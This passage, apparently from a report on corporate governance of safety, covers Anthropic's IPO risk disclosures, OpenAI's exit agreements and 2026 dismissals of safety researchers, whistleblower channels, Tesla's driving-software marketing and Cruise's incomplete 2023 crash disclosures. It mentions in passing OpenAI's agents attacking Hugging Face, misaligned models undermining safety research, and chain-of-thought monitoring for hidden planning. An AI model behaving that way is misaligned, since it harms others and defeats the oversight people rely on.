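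A range is more useful here than a single figure. Suppose the testers think the delay would lower the chance of failure by 1 to 6 percentage points. If the company counts only its own losses, the break-even is 4 points, which falls inside that range, so the company can't tell whether the delay is worth its cost. If it also counts outsiders' losses, the break-even is 0.8 points, so the delay is worth its cost even on the testers' lowest estimate. In this case, the decision depends more on whose losses the company counts than on the exact probability. That choice belongs to senior managers and the board, but they may not realize they are making it if finance gives them only one total.

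### What Anthropic told investors

To sell shares to the public in the United States, a company must describe the main risks to investors in a prospectus, Form S-1, filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic's filing became public on 26 October 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion when its shares began trading in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

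Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing. This part is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in the prospectus of Facebook's owner, Meta (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The finance professor Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list many risks. Anthropic's warning that its technology could threaten humanity is much less common.

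Several of the warnings concern decisions described earlier. Anthropic says it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, may fail to recognize which abilities it should restrict, and may not be able to introduce adequate safeguards as quickly as its models develop. Its models now do part of its safety research, and Nolan quotes a warning that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work.

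Anthropic also told investors about the risk of harm from everyday use. The New Republic quotes its statement that the effects of regular use on mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour "are not yet fully understood". Anthropic added that children may be especially vulnerable, and that withdrawing or retraining a released model could be very expensive. Its safety framework mostly leaves such harms to other policies, but they belong in a prospectus because they can cost shareholders money.

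Anthropic also told investors in the filing about past incidents. It said that in September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool to attack roughly 30 organizations, and that a few of the attacks succeeded.

Nolan and thezvi judged the candour of Anthropic's filing by different standards, so their conclusions are compatible. Nolan suggested it may contain the wildest set of risk disclosures from any company preparing to go public. thezvi, who compared the filing with the danger as he sees it, thought Anthropic played down both that danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and treated most alignment problems as ordinary technical matters.

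Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. This is largely because a prospectus is meant to inform investors. In the example above, the $4 billion of harm to outsiders would concern investors mainly to the extent that the company had to pay for it or lost customers over it.

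The people who write these warnings need to know what the testers have found. A company can mislead investors by describing a problem as merely possible after it has happened. In 2021, a US appeals court let shareholders pursue such a claim against Google's parent company, Alphabet. They alleged that when the company told investors its risks had not materially changed, senior managers already knew of a flaw that had exposed users' data.

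As a listed company, Anthropic has to update investors every quarter on important changes. Whether or not its safety framework gives finance and legal staff a role, they therefore have a regular reason to ask the safety teams for news.

### Investors' influence on a launch

Anthropic's filing describes how investors' money and safety decisions are connected when a model launches. According to Sharma, a specialist team examines before each release whether the model could help cyberattackers, and the company may then delay the model, restrict access or withhold it from general use. A board committee on safety and risk helps with oversight.

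Anthropic's shareholders have little formal power to prevent a costly launch delay. The founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) describes public shareholders as having no say in how the company is run.

Outside shareholders also have little power to demand a delay. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the board, but outside shareholders can sue to enforce the Trust's terms only if they hold at least 10 per cent of the relevant votes for a year and throughout the lawsuit. Sharma notes that other parties, such as the company and the voting trustees, have separate rights to enforce the terms.

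Investors can still apply pressure by selling their shares. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that if OpenAI released a stronger chatbot first, analysts might call Anthropic slow and question its managers harshly every quarter. Anthropic has not been listed long enough for this prediction to be tested.

Anthropic should be able to afford a delay. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to thezvi. A delay that cost $40 million would use about 0.03 per cent of that, and one that cost $1 billion would use less than 1 per cent. For now, its managers are more likely to worry about growth and the share price than about running out of money.

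OpenAI had published no prospectus by early December 2026, so outsiders cannot compare its warnings to investors with Anthropic's. It filed one confidentially in June and said that some of the things it wanted to do would probably be easier as a private company, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026).

In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year and gave safety as a reason, according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026). Safety may have influenced the timing, but in August the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had already told employees to expect a listing in 2027, or sooner if business went well enough. OpenAI's decision that autumn to shelve a planned release after safety tests is stronger evidence that it will accept a commercial cost for safety.

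### Advertising in ChatGPT

Finance also affects risk through the way a product earns money. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 over the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT and explained her reasons in the New York Times. According to a Scripps News summary of her essay, Hitzig argued that an advertising business based on what people have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and careers could give OpenAI reasons to influence users in ways nobody yet understands or can prevent. She thought the company might already be weakening its principles to increase engagement, as she believes Facebook did.

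Hitzig did not think advertising was wrong in itself, and she accepted that AI is expensive to run. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules, but feared the company would have growing financial reasons to break them later.

OpenAI had set out those rules in January. It said advertisements would help it offer ChatGPT to more people at little or no cost and would not affect the chatbot's answers. It also said it would keep advertisements away from sensitive subjects such as mental health, would not show conversations to advertisers and would not optimize ChatGPT for the time people spend on it. OpenAI did not respond when Scripps News asked for comment on Hitzig's resignation.

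The incentive she described is easy to see in a budget. Each extra hour of conversation adds to the company's computing costs, and a flat-fee subscriber pays nothing more for it, while a user who sees advertisements can bring in more revenue. A company that moves from subscriptions to advertising may therefore give its finance department a reason to welcome very long conversations, where safeguards tend to be weaker, when it previously had a reason to limit them. Subscriptions also give finance some reason to favor heavy use, because subscribers who use a product often are more likely to renew.

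OpenAI's promise about time spent addresses only part of this problem because it does not cover return visits. The company launched the flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025 partly because of that measure.

### Whether revenue pays for safety research

An obvious defence of advertising and other commercial pressures is that safety research costs money, which someone has to earn. Researchers who study frontier models also need access to them, and developers could not build these models without large revenues or investors who expect large revenues.

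A developer's revenue can grow without its safety researchers receiving more of it. OpenAI was growing quickly when, according to Fortune's sources, its leaders turned down the Superalignment team's requests. Practitioners at other companies also describe small budgets. The transfers of engineers in 2026 show that developers can move resources quickly, but OpenAI's transfer came soon after a serious incident, which may explain it better than revenue does.

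Published accounts do not settle whether revenue pays for safety. SAN reports that Anthropic spends almost all its revenue on research and development and expects the share to fall to 65 per cent in the coming years. This figure includes the cost of making models more capable, so outsiders could not tell from it whether safety spending had risen or fallen. A developer that wants to show that revenue does pay for safety could publish how much money and computing power its safety teams requested and received each year.

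The defence is also weaker in the short run than in the long run. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, the month after Hitzig resigned, so it could have paid for a good deal of safety research without advertisements. But it could not count on raising such sums indefinitely, because investors eventually expect the company to earn its own money.

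## HR: exit agreements, dismissals and channels for concerns

Employees of AI developers are often also investors in them, because part of their pay is equity, such as company shares. Business Insider notes that equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay. Staff accept a lower starting salary in the hope that their stake will one day be worth millions. They usually have to stay for some years before the equity vests, meaning it becomes theirs to keep.

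An employee who learns that a safeguard has failed may risk a lot of money by mentioning it. HR, usually with the legal department, writes and applies the terms that determine how much she risks.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported on the documents OpenAI gave to departing employees. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox reporter Kelsey Piper, who had seen the exit agreement. The agreement barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that it existed.

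Departing OpenAI employees who refused to sign the exit agreement risked losing their vested equity. The blogger Hasnain quotes Vox on a termination letter that gave people 60 days to sign a release of claims, which is a promise not to sue, if they wanted to keep their equity. The release came with a ban on criticizing the company. Gizmodo reports that some people had only a week to decide.

Vested equity is pay that an employee has already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to take it back was "egregious and unusual". OpenAI says it never carried out the threat, but people had reason to sign even if they doubted it would. If someone has $2 million in vested equity and sees a 5 per cent chance of losing it by refusing to sign, her expected loss is $100,000, which she can avoid by signing and giving up her freedom to criticize the company.

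Outsiders could also mistake former employees' silence for a lack of serious complaints, because those who signed could not mention the agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post based on an incomplete list of former staff, estimated that more than 500 people may have signed. Some of them had moved to jobs in safety evaluation or AI policy, where other people might rely on their opinion of OpenAI.

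The agreements may also have kept people from talking to the authorities. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported on a letter from OpenAI whistleblowers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, the whistleblowers claimed that staff could face penalties for raising concerns with federal regulators and had to give up their right to whistleblower compensation. Senator Chuck Grassley, who later introduced the federal whistleblower bill, wrote to Altman about the complaint on 1 August because he was concerned that the agreements might be stifling legally protected disclosures (Grassley, 2024).

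### What the executives knew

Altman apologized on X. He said the clause about cancelling equity should never have been in any OpenAI document, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

The documents that Vox obtained make this harder to accept. According to Gizmodo, papers containing the equity clauses carried the signatures of Altman, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, a common title for a head of HR. Chief operating officer Brad Lightcap reportedly signed the non-disclosure agreement.

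Altman's signature, dated 10 April 2023, was on incorporation documents. A chief executive can sign a long legal document without noticing one clause, so the signature doesn't prove that he knew how the company treated people who left. The condition in the termination letter is harder to overlook because it was in plain language, and Kwon and Yoon both signed the letter. Kwon told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. He took the blame for the delay.

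Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, rejected Altman's account in a 2025 court declaration, claiming that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew and how involved he was (Fortune, 2025). The declaration supported Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor. The signatures alone don't show whether Markov or Altman is right.

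Whatever Altman knew, the head of HR had signed a letter stating the condition. OpenAI's HR department therefore either saw no problem with the condition or did not get anyone to remove it for about five years.

### How the terms changed

Within days of the first article, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It said it would not enforce the ban on criticism and would remove it from its standard exit papers. Gizmodo cites a Bloomberg report that the company was releasing most former employees from the ban. When *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* appeared, only five people had publicly reported their release, though others may have received the letter without saying so.

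About two weeks after the exit terms became public, employees of AI companies published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". According to TechRepublic, the signatories wanted companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, stop retaliating against whistleblowers and create an anonymous way to report risks to the company, regulators and independent organizations. They also asked for a culture of open criticism, but accepted that companies could protect trade secrets.

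Removing a ban on criticism leaves confidentiality duties in place. A former employee can now call OpenAI reckless, but if her concern is about a model's design, she may not be able to explain it publicly without risking a breach of confidentiality.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three had argued for keeping a model's chain of thought readable. A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working through a problem, and staff can check it for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't.

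Korbak and Balesni had also helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had allowed to examine some of the records. METR had hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to help read them.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, describes what happened next. On 1 September, the technology news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI looked for the source of the story. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt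 on the messaging app Signal. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

On 8 October, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied being the source of the article and wrote that they had acted within their jobs and the working norms of the time. They said OpenAI was still developing its internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the investigation itself. They asked the company to keep its models' reasoning readable, give outside auditors the access Altman had promised, and clarify how employees may work with external safety organizations.

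OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express reproduces. The company wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the decisions were not about raising safety concerns. It also referred to a significant breach of trust that went beyond the matters in the letter, but did not describe the breach. It agreed that keeping models' reasoning readable requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

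### What is agreed, disputed and unknown

Both sides agree that Balesni and Korbak exchanged messages with Greenblatt on Signal, which OpenAI had not approved for this purpose. Korbak calls disappearing messages basic security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI says the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

They also agree that Wang had access to an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove it, but nobody did. She then opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had repeatedly accessed this inbox. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong.

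All three deny ever giving confidential information to an outsider. Balesni says he sent Greenblatt a proposal about readable reasoning only after OpenAI had authorized him to discuss it and he had removed company secrets. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI replied that the three broke its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

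The public still does not know which information OpenAI means or which rule covered it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that he received his explanation verbally, with no details of what he had said or when. The letter mentions rumours about a shared board-level memo, but the researchers say OpenAI never raised this with them. Nobody has publicly identified the source of the leak to The Information, and Greenblatt denies being the source.

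The researchers believe OpenAI used these rules as a pretext. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that they had been unusually outspoken. Balesni had written that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. But 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition in July to slow the development of AI, so criticism alone can't usually have been enough to get someone fired. OpenAI also had reason to worry about its secrets, because weeks earlier police had arrested a man accused of bugging its meeting rooms.

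Both explanations could be true, since a company can have a real complaint about how someone handled information and still punish that person more harshly for being a nuisance. HR could test for this by comparing the case with earlier breaches by people who had not criticized the company. OpenAI has published no such comparison. In April 2024 it had dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

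Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that on 29 October twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it considered this a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November, and it is unclear whether OpenAI gave any.

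### Rules for talking to outside evaluators

Even if OpenAI is right that all three researchers seriously broke its rules, their colleagues still have to guess what those rules are, because the company has not said publicly what the three did, and the three say nobody has told them either. An employee who answers an evaluator's question may help find a fault, but she gains little and could lose her job. If she can't tell whether she is allowed to answer, she probably won't. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but one would expect them to react this way.

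OpenAI has a fair reason to keep the details of a dismissal private, since they concern individuals and might reveal confidential information. It could still explain the rule without discussing the people involved. For example, HR could tell all staff that they may discuss test results with an approved evaluator, must not describe a model's internal design and must use the company's messaging system.

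Evaluators have found that rules on sensitive information need a good deal of detail. METR (2026) gives its staff standard replies to sensitive questions, guidance on difficult cases and a list of easy mistakes, including some that few people would think of on their own. One is to put sensitive information in the name of a calendar event, which then appears on the screen outside a meeting room. Another is to confirm that METR does not have access to something, because a listener can infer what it does have.

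When Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like" access to its offices and systems in October 2026, it adopted the rule that employees should share information with METR unless it belongs to an excluded category, such as model architectures, which the company considers likely to leak. An employee who is unsure can therefore assume by default that she may answer. The exclusion has a drawback, though, because the researchers at OpenAI were worried about the design of a model.

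OpenAI's arrangements with its four outside assessors, announced in November, are stricter. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people.

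This rule is clear, but it gives an employee with a complaint little privacy. Suppose a support agent notices that reports of one failure keep disappearing from the queue. She is unlikely to be on a list of approved researchers, and if she writes to Apollo, her employer will find out before she can explain the problem. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. According to thezvi, all three dismissed researchers consider the arrangement a retreat from Altman's promise.

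### Channels inside OpenAI and Anthropic

An employee who doesn't want to take a concern to an outsider can use her company's internal channel. OpenAI introduced an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, a month before the exit agreements became public, and later published its policy on raising concerns. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes rules for reporting violations of it. The table compares the two.

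| | OpenAI's policy on raising concerns | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | employees | staff |
| Subject | misconduct and AI safety | violations of the policy |
| Who receives the report | a manager, HR, the legal department or the Integrity Line | the Responsible Scaling Officer, with at least one executive outside the officer's control available; a board member if the report concerns the officer |
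| What protects the reporter | a ban on harassment and retaliation; the right to report to government agencies | a promise of protection; limits on non-disparagement clauses |

OpenAI's channel covers more subjects. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), an accountant or support agent can use the same routes as a researcher, although California's strongest protections probably don't apply to accountants or support agents. OpenAI has since revised the policy, and the new version deals with AI safety concerns separately from misconduct. This could help someone who thinks a model is dangerous even though nobody has broken a rule.

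The 2024 policy lists managers, HR and lawyers as recipients of reports, but they all work for the executives whom a report may criticize. An employee who objected to the exit agreements in 2023 could have complained to HR or to Kwon, but Kwon and the head of HR had both signed the termination letter. Anthropic's rule for reports about its Responsible Scaling Officer avoids this problem for that one official by bringing in a director.

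Neither policy clearly covers the conversations that led to the dismissals. OpenAI states that employees have the right to report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general, but METR is a private nonprofit, so that right doesn't cover reports to it. The researchers had also raised their concerns inside the company in other ways. Balesni posted in a Slack channel that included the chief scientist, and discussed his proposal with a senior executive and a board member. There is no public sign that any of the three used the Integrity Line, which would have been an odd choice for people already arguing their case openly.

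A promise not to retaliate may also be hard to enforce. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, explains that an internal policy usually gives employees no legal rights unless it explicitly says so, and that many American technology workers have contracts that let the company dismiss them at will. The group cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90 per cent of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't prove that reporting internally is riskier than reporting externally, because if most whistleblowers go to their own company first, they would make up most of the cases even if the risks were equal.

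Outsiders know very little about how often anyone uses these channels. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to publish how many reports they receive, which departments the reports come from or what happens to them. AIWI claims to have evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's policy. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of developers, OpenAI could link to a public policy, while two other companies kept theirs private and one preferred not to answer. The Information later reported that OpenAI had updated its policy after Anthropic took similar steps. It also reported that both companies had lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

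A published figure of zero hotline reports in a year may mean that the company has no problems or that nobody trusts the hotline. HR could find out which by asking staff in an anonymous survey whether they had seen something worth reporting and decided not to report it. If 40 people answer yes in a year with two reports, most concerns are not reaching the channel.

### Pay and promotion

The 2024 reform protected vested equity, but an employee who loses her job normally still loses her unvested equity. She may therefore have more to lose by speaking up while she works for the company than after she leaves. Suppose she has $1 million due to vest over the next two years and thinks that objecting to a launch would raise her chance of dismissal by 2 percentage points. By her estimate, objecting carries an expected loss of $20,000, even if the company has never punished anyone for it.

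Dismissals are rarer than decisions about bonuses and promotion, which can also discourage people but attract much less publicity. An engineer who releases a popular feature can show her manager the usage figures. A tester who delays the same feature by a month may have prevented an accident, but she can't show that it would have happened. The engineer can therefore more easily tell a promotion panel what she achieved. A support agent has the same problem as the tester if she spends an hour documenting one disturbing conversation while her colleagues close ten tickets.

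There is little public evidence of how AI developers rate staff who raise safety concerns. A review panel could judge whether a finding was well documented, went to the right person and proved accurate, without considering whether it delayed the launch. Paying for each concern raised would be a mistake, because people would report trivial ones. HR could also compare the ratings of people who raised a safety concern with their ratings from the year before. If their ratings usually drop under the same manager after they raise a concern, HR has reason to investigate that manager, even if each low rating looks justified on its own.

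## Marketing and public statements at Tesla and Cruise

Even if staff report safety findings freely, the public mostly learns about a product from marketing and communications staff. Tesla and Cruise, two developers of driving software, both got into trouble over what they told the public. Tesla sells cars with software that steers and brakes but needs an attentive driver. Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco.

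### Tesla's manuals and its advertising

Tesla tells drivers in the owner's manual, on the car's screen and in a YouTube video that they must stay vigilant and in full control. It stressed this in an April 2024 briefing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, about a free trial of its "Full Self-Driving" software, according to ABC News' *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive*.

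From May 2021, Tesla's website used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed for short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves then and still could not in December 2025, according to *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), a statement by California's Department of Motor Vehicles. A buyer could easily think Tesla was describing the car on sale, although the word "designed" can also describe an aim that engineers have not yet reached.

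In May 2024, NHTSA official Gregory Magno emailed Tesla about seven of its posts on X that showed disengaged drivers using its driving software. He thought the posts might encourage people to see the car as a chauffeur or robotaxi, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla Was Told to Temper Robotaxi Fervor Months Before US Probe* (2024). In one, Tesla reposted the story of someone who used the software to travel 13 miles to an emergency room during a heart attack. Another showed a 50-minute drive home from a sporting event.

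Magno asked Tesla to make its public messages consistent with its user instructions (IoT World Today, *Tesla Scrutinized for Misleading Robotaxi, Full Self-Driving Claims*), but he did not order it to. Tesla replied that its manual and other materials tell drivers the car is not autonomous (KSL, *US agency raises concerns about Tesla Full Self-Driving social media posts*). They do, but Magno's complaint was that Tesla's posts contradicted the manual. He had also pointed out that social media reach the public better than manuals do.

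A post can mislead even if the customer's story is true. Suppose drivers have to prevent a crash on one trip in 1,000. On the other 999 trips, a customer could honestly post a video of the car driving without help. A company that reposts only those videos doesn't show its followers how often drivers have to intervene.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.4 million Teslas with the software after three reported collisions and a fatal crash (Digital Trends' *Tesla posts exaggerate self-driving capacity, safety regulators say*). The agency published Magno's email the next month. This timing does not show that the posts contributed to the crashes.

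### California's case over "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

The California DMV began a case against Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in November 2023. Tesla then replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Liedtke's *California threatens Tesla with 30-day suspension of sales license* reports that administrative law judge Juliet Cox found, after five days of hearings in July 2025, that Tesla had marketed the software deceptively for years.

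Tesla's defence was that the DMV had known about the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) calls this brazen, but a company can reasonably expect to keep using a name that a regulator has accepted for years. However, the regulator's silence does not help buyers understand that they must supervise the car. Cox wrote that the naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

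Cox proposed suspending both licences for 30 days. In December 2025, the California DMV adopted her findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and said it would suspend the dealer licence unless Tesla dealt with the term "Autopilot" within 60 days. Tesla stopped using the term in its California marketing. In February 2026, the DMV confirmed that it would not suspend sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DMV decides not to suspend Tesla sales in California over deceptive marketing* (2026).

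Tesla lost no days of sales in California, and the case ended almost five years after the advertising began. Under the remedy, Tesla can still use the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", so buyers still have to work out how a car can be fully self-driving and also need supervision.

Private lawsuits against Tesla have had mixed results. A federal appeals court decertified a class action by buyers because they had no proof that they all saw the same statement on Tesla's website about its cars' hardware, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The decision did not depend on whether the statement was true. In 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot and ordered it to pay $240 million.

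These cases reveal little about who inside Tesla approved the names, advertisements and posts. But Tesla had printed the limit in its own manual, so marketing staff could have noticed the conflict without seeing a confidential test report. They may have found it hard to object, because asking for more modest wording would have meant contradicting chief executive Elon Musk. The Los Angeles Times notes that he has claimed for more than ten years that a Tesla can drive itself as safely as a human.

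### What Cruise staff knew by the next morning

Much more is known about Cruise's internal decisions. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how Cruise had dealt with regulators after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. Cruise published their report in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024).

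At about 9:29 p.m., a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who had entered the crosswalk against a red light. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise taxi, and the Nissan's driver fled. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet as it moved forward to get out of traffic, because its software had misclassified its collision with her as a side collision.

A contractor at the scene saw blood two to three car lengths from where the taxi finally stopped. His photographs were in the company's incident database by 2:23 a.m. At 3:45 a.m., Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, inferred from technical data that the car might have moved one or two car lengths with the woman underneath, and he posted this in a Slack channel with 77 people.

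The best evidence was a 45-second video from nine cameras. It was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system sent no alert until it had finished processing the rest of the car's data at 6:28 a.m., so staff worked without the video for more than four hours.

Cruise staff discussed the dragging at a 6:00 a.m. crisis meeting. During the meeting, chief operating officer Gil West messaged six other senior leaders about the dragging, including chief executive Kyle Vogt. The senior leadership team discussed it again at 6:45. In total, 109 people, plus staff in five conference rooms, attended one or both meetings. An engineer's finding had reached the chief executive in about three hours.

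Yet some people who needed the information said they had missed it. Prashanthi Raman, vice president of global government affairs, is listed as attending the 6:00 meeting but said she still did not know about the dragging when she briefed the mayor's office three hours later. Chief legal officer Jeff Bleich said he learned of the dragging around noon. An attendance list shows that the company had a chance to inform someone, but not that the person understood the finding or knew what to do with it.

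### What Cruise told the press

The first news stories blamed the taxi and left out the Nissan, partly because the fire department's statement did not mention it. Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan's part in the crash, so its executives had good reason to correct the reports. Raman wrote to a colleague that the company was "under siege".

At 12:16 a.m., communications staff drafted background points for reporters, including that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The staff did not know this was misleading, and the video they had did not show the car's later movement.

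By the 6:45 meeting, senior leaders knew that the car had moved again. Vogt, the communications vice president, McLear, and others discussed whether to amend the company's published statement, which did not mention the dragging. They decided not to change it, and one participant recalled a worry that editing it would damage Cruise's credibility. McLear wanted to avoid another round of news coverage and argued that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press". After the meeting, one employee told another that the leaders were leaning toward "not sharing unless we're backed into a corner".

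A company may sometimes choose not to volunteer a fact to reporters, but it has no right to repeat a statement it knows is wrong. Cruise's communications staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had come to a "complete stop", and showed them a slowed-down version of the short video, which ended before the dragging. ABC News published the claim at 9:48 a.m., six hours after Wood's message.

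On 5 October, a *Forbes* reporter asked Cruise whether the car had dragged the woman, as a local politician had told him. Cruise chose not to answer. His article the next day appears to have been the first public report of the dragging.

The "complete stop" sentence stayed in Cruise's prepared material until 13 October. A communications employee who was about to use it again asked the legal department about it, and a lawyer replied, "I don't think we can say this." Wood agreed, and Cruise deleted the sentence. The check took only a few messages, and Cruise could have done it the morning after the crash.

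### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise planned to show officials the full video and wait for questions. Before the NHTSA meeting on 3 October, deputy general counsel Alicia Fenrick called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team prepared an answer in case NHTSA asked about it. During the meeting, Wood's home internet connection kept failing while he played the video. At least two participants recalled that he once paused it after the impact to take questions and never resumed. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon.

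An hour after the NHTSA meeting began, Cruise met with the California DMV. David Estrada, who led government affairs, had already emailed the DMV's director a summary of the crash that left out the dragging. Nobody disputes that Cruise also failed to mention the dragging in the meeting. The DMV says Cruise's video ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise participants said they showed the full version, and a forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive.

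The video played properly that afternoon in a meeting with the city's police, fire and transport officials. They noticed the second movement and asked about it, and Cruise staff confirmed it. Two of the four Cruise employees present had never seen the video before, and one compared the moment to a "jolt of lightning".

By then, engineers had shown the senior leaders a detailed analysis of the car's movements. Engineering and safety staff had also asked whether Cruise should take its taxis off the road until it had a fix, but Vogt and West decided the data did not justify doing so. Nobody called NHTSA or the DMV to make sure they knew about the dragging. The leaders closed the virtual "war room" that evening.

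Cruise's written reports to NHTSA were incomplete too. The rules require a description of what happened before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging drafted the first report. Under company policy, Fenrick and communications director Erik Moser had to approve it. Fenrick had discussed the car's second movement that morning, but the report left it out.

For the next report, the paralegal asked colleagues for updates on the incident and the woman's condition. One replied, "Unfortunately no," referring only to her condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and told NHTSA there were no updates. Cruise did not mention that the car had pulled her forward until its third report, in November, after GM urged the company to include it.

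### Motive and penalties

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence it reviewed did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. The firm considered it implausible that Cruise would hide the video from the DMV while sending it to NHTSA and showing it to city officials the same day. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators and a misunderstanding of the company's obligations to them. Nobody had taken charge of making sure every agency received all the facts.

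This conclusion covers only what Cruise's leaders intended to tell regulators. They knowingly left the dragging out of what they told reporters. Some employees also recalled hearing that a colleague was relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging. Most of these accounts were second-hand, and relief after a meeting would not prove that anyone had planned to hide the dragging from the DMV.

The lawyers who investigated did not interview the regulators who said Cruise had misled them. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the law firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions. The report's criticism of Cruise's leaders makes it more credible, though that criticism did the company less harm by January because many of those leaders had already left.

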